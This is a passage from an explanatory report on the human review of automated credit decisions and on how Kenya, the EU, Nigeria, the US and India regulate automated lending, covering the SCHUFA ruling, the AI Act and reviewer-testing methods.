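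The cost matters less for an average loan than these totals suggest. At the earlier rate of KSh 432 an hour, ten minutes of staff time costs KSh 72, or 0.4 percent of a KSh 18,000 loan. For the KSh 480 M-Shwari loan, KSh 72 would be twice the fee. For larger phone loans, delay may be a bigger problem than cost, since someone who applies at midnight would have to wait for an officer to start work.

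A lender will pay to review refusals if the share it correctly reverses exceeds *c*/*G*, where *c* is the cost of a review and *G* is what the lender earns from each correct reversal. In the invented example, a loan to the trader without the false record earns KSh 90 on average, so four in five reviews would have to end in a correct reversal. If a trader who repays also brings in KSh 2,000 from later loans, *G* rises to about KSh 1,900 and the required share falls to about 4 percent. Neither calculation includes the loan's value to the trader, so lenders that consider only their own profit will review too few refusals. This is an argument for a legal right to ask for a review.

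Reviewing borderline applications is cheap but poorly suited to this problem. The lender roughly breaks even on applicants near the cut-off, so reversing a decision there makes little difference to it. Reviewing all refusals would also reach good borrowers whose false records put them far from the cut-off, but would cost four times as much. Appeals cost the least but miss applicants who don't ask for one.

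A lender can partly make up for this by checking a random sample of refusals. If 5 percent of refusals rest on false records, a sample of 400 should contain about 20 of them. Checking the sample would take 67 hours and let the lender estimate the rate to within about two percentage points. If most of the errors involved reassigned phone numbers, the lender could then search for every similar refusal, including those of people who never complained.

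### Mutiso's proposals

Mutiso argues for managing lending models better instead of banning them. In his view, every bank, SACCO and digital lender that buys a scoring system should get four things from the vendor: a description of the training data, error rates for different groups of customers, evidence of bias testing, and a log of decisions that outsiders can audit. Each model should have a named owner who reports to the lender's board, and each automated refusal should come with a plain-language explanation.

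He also asked for new rules within twelve months. The central bank would lead on AI in finance, and lenders would keep a register of their models. Borrowers would get reasons for an automated refusal, a way to correct their data, and human review on request. They could also take their repayment history to another lender. Mutiso would treat opaque, autonomous systems as high-risk but exempt mature scorecards that people can understand.

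Much of this is close to what Green wants, because it makes an institution answer for the whole system. Error rates by customer group would reveal problems that no officer could see in a single application. Naming an owner would make responsibility clearer than a clerk's signature does. The proposal to combine reasons, corrections and review is also sensible, because an applicant who knows why the lender refused her is more likely to spot a false record.

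The exemption for simple scorecards is harder to defend. The model that rejected the trader had three factors that anyone could follow, and the decision was still wrong because the data was wrong. Data protection law already requires lenders to give borrowers several of the rights on Mutiso's list, so his members could provide those without waiting for new rules. A register or an audit log protects borrowers only if someone outside the lender reads it.

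### What makes a review meaningful

Reviewers need enough time to do more than confirm the score. Hindi (2025) reports in *Green* that Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to get through. An officer who spends ten minutes on each application can review 48 in an eight-hour day. If the lender expects 500 a day, the officer has less than a minute for each.

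They also need information from outside the model. In the trader's case, that means the original repayment record, the date she registered her phone number, and her own account of what happened. A lender could also ask reviewers to record a provisional decision before they see the score, so that the score does not influence how they read the file.

Reviewers must be able to use their authority in practice. Some of Credit2B's suppliers could already depart from its recommendations, though some employees needed approval from senior managers to do so. The suppliers' behaviour changed when Credit2B put a slider on the screen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers know they may override the system and that overriding it should not hurt their careers, for example by lowering their output figures. The car-loan underwriters show the opposite danger, so a lender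 should not reward reviewers for approving more loans either.

Lenders should also measure how often reviewers overturn decisions, and whether they were right to. A rate near zero could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking. To find out which, a lender can add cases with known errors to the reviewers' work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests including known-wrong cases in training, and the same cases would work as a regular test. If a reviewer finds 10 of 50 planted errors, her *h* is about 20 percent, and her agreement with the model on other cases is weak evidence of the model's quality.

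Repayment shows whether reviewers were right to overturn refusals. The invented lender breaks even at a default rate of 10.3 percent, so if its reviewers overturned 500 refusals, it would lose money on single loans if more than about 52 of those borrowers defaulted. It would have to exclude from this count any loans it approved at a loss to correct its own mistakes. Kenyan regulators could ask banks and digital credit providers for the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and the default rate on loans approved after reviewers overturn a refusal. A lender that could not supply these figures would have no evidence that its human review improves decisions.

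## How do other countries regulate automated lending?

Like Kenya, the European Union and Nigeria use data protection law to restrict solely automated decisions. American law focuses on the reasons a lender gives for refusing a loan, whether a person or a machine made the decision. India's central bank regulates digital lending and has received advice on AI, which it has not made binding.

### The European Union's rule on automated decisions

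Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to banks, other lenders and scoring companies. It is worded much like section 35 of Kenya's Act, and both cover only solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so a lender can't easily argue that a refusal is too minor to count.

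Article 22 allows the same three exceptions as section 35 (contract, legal authorisation and consent), but the consent must be explicit. When the lender relies on the contract or consent, the applicant has the right to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 is a "prohibition in principle", and that a lender can infringe it even if no applicant has invoked it. The court rejected the reading that, because the article describes a right, a lender may automate freely until somebody objects. A Kenyan court could apply this reasoning to section 35, but it would not have to.

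### When a score counts as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

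The court disagreed, ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application.

The judges were worried that a gap in the law would keep the applicant from getting an explanation she had a right to. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

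The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee review each application. Suppose a bank's loan officers examine 1,000 applications with low scores from an outside company and refuse 990 of them. The scoring company has probably still made automated decisions, even though an officer took part in every case. If the officers refused only 600, this would be much less certain, because the court did not set a threshold.

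The article covers any automated processing, whether or not the score comes from AI. Under the European approach, Kenya's three credit reference bureaus could therefore be making automated decisions even though none of them reported using AI. The large Kenyan bank that bases 85 percent of its final score on a bureau's score would be an obvious case to examine. That percentage alone would not settle whether the bureau is making the decision, because the bank also checks what the customer can afford. A court would want to know how often a poor bureau score leads to a refusal.

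A scoring company covered by Article 22 needs one of the exceptions. The German court thought SCHUFA would have to rely on a law authorising its scores. It seriously doubted that Germany's law qualified, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

### What a lender has to explain

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and Kenya's regulations use the same phrase. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the phrase in a February 2025 case. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

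According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible for an automated credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result.

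This would help the trader whose record contained a stranger's late repayment. A lender that cited only her low inflow would not have told her which of her data it used. If it told her she would have got the loan without the late repayment, she would know what to dispute.

A company can still claim that part of the explanation is a trade secret, but it must then give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. A national law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. SCHUFA would therefore no longer be able to refuse OQ's request just by saying that the weights were secret.

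### New rules for consumer loans

Article 22 leaves out decisions in which a person has a real say. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, covers many of these. Its main protection applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a loan officer makes the decision after reading a model's score. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell her without delay. If the assessment was automated, it must also tell her about her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

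The directive also requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use information from social networks or rely exclusively on credit history. They may lend only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed. A lender that later finds it made the assessment incorrectly, for example because of a model's error, can't cancel the loan or worsen its terms unless the consumer knowingly withheld or falsified information.

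The directive requires EU countries to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). The rules protect only consumers, so a trader who borrows for her business would have to rely on the GDPR instead.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties that begin before a lender assesses any applicants. It classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. The exact boundaries of this category are not yet settled. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* included a separate section on credit scoring.

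The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make it keep logs automatically. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the Act specifically mentions the danger that they will rely too much on its output, known as automation bias. A lender that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Before first using a credit-scoring system, the lender must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. These duties do not require an employee to decide each application.

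These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards for developers were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses and warns companies not to treat the change as a general pause.

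Some lenders may avoid the duties for much longer. The Act will cover a system already in use on that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could install a scoring model in November 2027 and stay outside the high-risk rules until it changed the design significantly. How long a bank can do this will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a design change. A bank that retrains its model every month changes the weights each time, but may keep the same factors and type of model for years.

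The postponement came with a change that should make bias audits easier. Lenders may now use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias in their systems, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. Kenyan lenders have no equally clear permission.

### Nigeria

Section 37 of Nigeria's *Data Protection Act* (2023) closely resembles Article 22. It gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The section has the same three exceptions, though it does not require consent to be explicit. It also gives people the rights to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. It applies to both banks and non-bank lenders.

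Nigeria's right to an explanation is weaker than Europe's or Kenya's. Section 34 lets a person find out that automated decision-making exists, how significant it is and what consequences to expect, but it does not mention the logic involved. A borrower who is refused a loan might therefore have to contest the decision without knowing the reason for it, unless she found it in the copy of her personal data that she can also get under section 34.

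Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) regulates digital lending through its *Digital, Electronic, Online, or Non-Traditional Consumer Lending Regulations, 2025* (2025), which took effect on 21 July 2025 and cover unsecured consumer loans, including airtime and mobile data advances. The regulations' definition of a lender excludes licensed banks. The FCCPC's *Digital, Electronic, Online, or Non-Traditional Consumer Lending Guidelines 2025* (2025) also exempt financial institutions licensed by Nigeria's central bank, but these institutions must notify the FCCPC if they offer consumer credit other than ordinary money loans.

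The regulations state that "automatic or pre-authorized lending is strictly prohibited", and the FCCPC's announcement, *Digital Lending* (2025), repeats the ban. The sentence is part of a rule that lenders may give credit only to consumers who actively request it, so it most naturally forbids loans that nobody asked for, such as an airtime advance sent automatically whenever a customer's balance runs out. It does not obviously apply when a customer requests a loan and software approves it within seconds. The regulations don't define "automatic", so a stricter reading is possible but unlikely.

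Before a company can lend, it must get approval from Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) and disclose its apps. It may have no more than five. In the application form, the FCCPC asks the company to confirm that the apps will not have access to call logs, contacts or photos. The FCCPC also asks for evidence that the apps meet standards for security and data quality, but not for the scoring model or its error rates.

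A company can pilot a new service for 90 days, renewable once, with at most 100 customers and ₦1 million of total lending. A pilot this small can show whether the app works, but it gives little evidence of whether the model works. If 10 of 100 borrowers default, the true default rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 percent.

For each loan, a lender in Nigeria must assess whether the consumer can repay sustainably. It must tell the consumer if it declines the request, but the regulations don't require it to say why. It must resolve complaints within 24 hours, or 48 if that is impracticable. Kenya's data protection law has no fixed deadline for human review, though software or an untrained employee could meet Nigeria's deadline with a useless reply.

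Nigeria's penalties are heavier than those under Kenya's data protection law. The FCCPC can fine a company up to ₦100 million or 1 percent of its turnover, whichever is greater. A lender with a turnover of ₦1 billion could be fined a tenth of that, while Kenya's data protection fines can't exceed 1 percent of a lender's turnover. Directors risk personal fines of up to ₦50 million and disqualification for up to five years.

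Enforcement has been slower than the FCCPC intended. The agency set a compliance deadline of 5 January 2026, according to the law firm Templars' *The FCCPC Sets Deadline for Registration of Digital Lenders* (2025), but an industry association of mobile service providers sued and a court order halted the regulations. The Federal High Court in Lagos dismissed the suit on 20 July, according to Channels Television's *Court Backs FCCPC’s Oversight Of Airtime Lending* (2026), and FCCPC (2026) announced the same day that it had resumed work. The case was about the agency's power to regulate these lenders, so it did not settle how section 37 applies to a loan.

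### The United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but federal law has no general right against automated loan decisions. The duty to give reasons applies to banks and non-bank lenders, whether a loan officer, a points table or a neural network made the decision.

Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. If it refuses the loan, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. A lender whose model is too complex to produce specific reasons therefore has a legal problem even if the model is accurate.

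Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender that uses a scoring system may identify its reasons by comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the cut-off. It may also use another method that gives similar results. In the invented example, comparing the trader with the average applicant made her late repayment the leading reason and low inflow the second, so her notice should mention the falsely recorded late repayment.

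The American approach would give her the information to object, but the Act wouldn't oblige the lender to reconsider or give her a right to have a person review the case. This is more useful to an applicant who can correct a record and apply elsewhere than to one who needs an exception.

In a review of 2025, the law firm Troutman (2026) described an unprecedented rollback of federal oversight under President Trump, especially visible in fair lending, which covers discrimination against borrowers. Weaker supervision doesn't remove the duty to give reasons, because that duty comes from an Act of Congress. But a lender that sends vague or inaccurate reasons now has less cause to expect a federal regulator to notice.

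Troutman also points to the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, which accelerated courts' shift away from deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. If a regulator and a lender disagree about how specific the lender's reasons for a complex model's decision must be, the regulator can no longer count on a judge to prefer its view.

### India

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, issued its Digital Lending Directions in May 2025. They apply to banks and the non-bank finance companies that it regulates, and make these lenders responsible for the apps and agents they use. Before making a loan, a lender must obtain information about the applicant's economic circumstances, such as age, occupation and income. Its app may not read the borrower's contact list or call logs. The lender can't automatically raise a credit limit without the borrower's explicit agreement, and the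 borrower can cancel the loan without a penalty during a cooling-off period.

These rules control the data and the terms of the loan, but they don't require an officer to approve it. India's data protection Act of 2023 has no equivalent of Article 22.

A committee appointed by the Reserve Bank addressed AI more directly in an August 2025 report, which proposed a framework for the "responsible and ethical enablement" of AI in finance. The report set out seven principles and 26 recommendations. One principle is that AI should support human decisions and defer to human judgment, while another favours innovation over restraint. The recommendations include that boards approve an AI policy and that customers know when they are dealing with AI. The report was advice to the central bank, so a lender would not break the law merely by ignoring it. The same is true of the Kenyan warning, though only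 the committee's report was published in full.

### Does anyone forbid automated loan decisions?

None of the four jurisdictions forbids loan decisions made by AI alone outright. The European Union comes closest, because a lender there can leave the decision to software only under an exception. Nigeria's section 37 has a similar structure, but no ruling has established that it works as a prohibition, as one has in Europe.

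| Rules | Lenders covered | Before the decision | During the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy and consumer credit law | Banks and non-banks | Tell people about automated decisions | Software decides alone only under an exception | Explanation and human review on request |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Banks and non-banks | Manage risks, check data, assess effects on rights | Trained staff oversee the system | Keep logs and monitor the system |
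| Nigerian data protection law | Banks and non-banks | Have a lawful basis for using the data | Software decides alone only under an exception | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| Nigerian digital lending regulations | Mainly non-banks | Get approval and disclose apps | Assess ability to repay | Notify refusals and resolve complaints in 48 hours |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Banks and non-banks | No step specific to automation | No discrimination, whoever decides | Specific reasons for a refusal |
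| Indian digital lending directions | Banks and regulated non-banks | Obtain the applicant's economic details | No automatic rise in a credit limit without agreement | Cooling-off period and a complaints process |

How unusual the Kenyan warning is depends on what the central bank meant. If banks may never let AI decide alone, the rule is stricter than in any of these places, since even Article 22 has exceptions for contracts and consent. If a person must review every refusal before the bank sends it, the rule is still stricter than the European one, which requires a review only when the applicant asks. For the invented bank with 10,000 applications a day, reviewing every refusal would take 333 hours of staff time, compared with seven hours for reviewing only when applicants ask.

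Requiring the central bank to approve each model would also be new. The FCCPC approves lenders and their apps, and under the EU's AI Act the developer of a credit-scoring system checks its own compliance. A supervisor that approved each model would need staff who could test them and would have to decide how much a bank could change a model before seeking approval again.

The Central Bank of Kenya's warning is also unusual because it addresses banks and leaves out non-bank lenders, although the central bank supervises both. Nigeria wrote its digital lending regulations mainly for non-banks, where it had seen harassment and misuse of data, and left banks to their own supervisor. European and American rules give applicants the same basic rights whether a bank or a phone lender turns them down.
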